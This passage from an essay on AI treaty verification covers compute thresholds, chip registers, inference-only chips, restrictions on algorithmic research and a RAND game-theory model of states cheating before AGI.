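The lower limit for post-training exists mainly because of models that developers built before the treaty. As of mid-2025, by the draft's count, 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. States can't recall downloaded copies, but they might be able to stop large modifications to them. Any further training of an older model counts as post-training, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by calling it a new run. Prompting doesn't count because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

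To enforce these limits, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would register them within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. According to the draft, clusters below the limit should be too slow for illegal training. At full speed, 16 H100s can perform about 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP a week, so they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

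The draft's margin is much smaller for post-training. Someone could use the same 16 chips, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, to break the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in a little over ten weeks at full speed, or about six months at a more realistic 40 per cent. The 10,000 long answers in the earlier hacking example, at 10^21 FLOP altogether, would take these chips less than 18 hours at full speed, and neither a chip register nor a training limit would reveal that attack.

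Better algorithms would also weaken the limits, so the draft restricts research into improving them. Its agency would define the banned research, and in an emergency the agency's head could change the definition immediately, for up to 30 days without further approval. Checking for banned research would be much harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to search for it in everything people ask AI models to do and everything the models produce. This would mean scanning an enormous amount of private material, and would work only if monitors covered nearly all the relevant chips. It would also miss research done without AI models.

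### Chips that cannot train

An inspector could check what a chip is able to do instead of what it is doing. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips suitable for training and make only chips that run existing models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, say the pause could last a decade or more. Some of the chips could have an approved model's weights built permanently into their circuits.

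This would make the line between training and use physical. Inspectors could examine a chip's design and watch the few factories able to make it, without reading anyone's conversations with a model. A body would still have to approve the models, so capability tests would remain part of the system.

The existing chips would be a problem for years. The English version of the essay, in Mint, acknowledges that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of these chips. Fithian argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips would be hard to hide, because companies record such expensive equipment in their tax accounts. He also estimates that training Astra took more than 100,000 chips, and a cheat would have to run that many for months while pretending to use them for something else.

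Until the old chips wore out, somebody would have to check that they were only running models, not training them. *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training* lists three methods, and its author thinks any one of them would be enough with today's algorithms. Inspectors could account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, wipe their memory every few minutes, or recalculate enough of their outputs to leave almost no room for hidden data. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards.

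Inference-only chips might also help with training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. If the chips could load new weights, a developer might use them to generate the model's attempts at tasks and keep a small stock of old chips for the updates. Building the weights permanently into the chips would prevent this, because the model changes after each update. It wouldn't stop anyone from training a smaller model elsewhere on an approved model's answers, or from getting more out of the approved model with better software.

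Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying entirely on checks that no training is taking place. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. A government that wants to keep improving its medical models, for example, may reject a treaty with no way to tell permitted training from prohibited training.

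### Oversight at home as evidence abroad

A government can't show a rival what its companies are doing if it doesn't know itself. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Sytsma and Moon build this into a model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

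A much simpler calculation shows the main effects. Suppose that cheating brings a gain worth 10 points and that a state caught cheating loses 4 points for every year left before AGI:

| Years until AGI | Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating | Does cheating pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 12 | No |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 10.8 | No |
| 2 | 100% | 8 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but RAND's model has the same pattern. Better oversight makes cheating more likely to be detected and can sustain an agreement, but once both sides think AGI is near, too little time remains to punish cheating. Fear of a shared catastrophe also deters some cheating. For this last period before AGI, RAND recommends preparing penalties and rewards that would apply after AGI arrives. It is hard to see how anyone would enforce them on a state that had just won the race.

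RAND advises governments to treat registers of compute, licences, audits and incident reports as part of national security. It also suggests helping a rival set up its own oversight, because the more reluctant side limits what agreement is feasible. This fits Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system and expand it. Domestic triggers could supply much of the evidence for a treaty, provided the other side can check that the records are genuine.

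### Which triggers suit which inspector

A national regulator with access to the company can use every kind of trigger. Company spending is the easiest to check, since accountants already audit it. Stage gates before training and internal use are practical, because the regulator can compare permission records with what employees say. Capability thresholds are harder to check, but the regulator can at least choose its own tests and insist on seeing the strongest version of the model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes a similar plan by Amodei for a federal law, under which companies would assess risks before each training run and before internal use, and embedded evaluators would check whether they followed the rules.

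For a treaty between rivals, the best trigger is a compute threshold backed by a register of chips. The threshold should be far above what an undeclared cluster could reach in a few months, so that cheating would take enough chips to risk being noticed. The treaty could also require each side to declare large training runs before they start, because a run of that size occupies hardware that the other side can look for. Rivals probably can't rely on a capability threshold, or on a gate before internal use, unless they let each other's inspectors into their laboratories. They could promise to apply both at home and report that each declared run had passed its review, but neither side could tell how strict the other's review had been.
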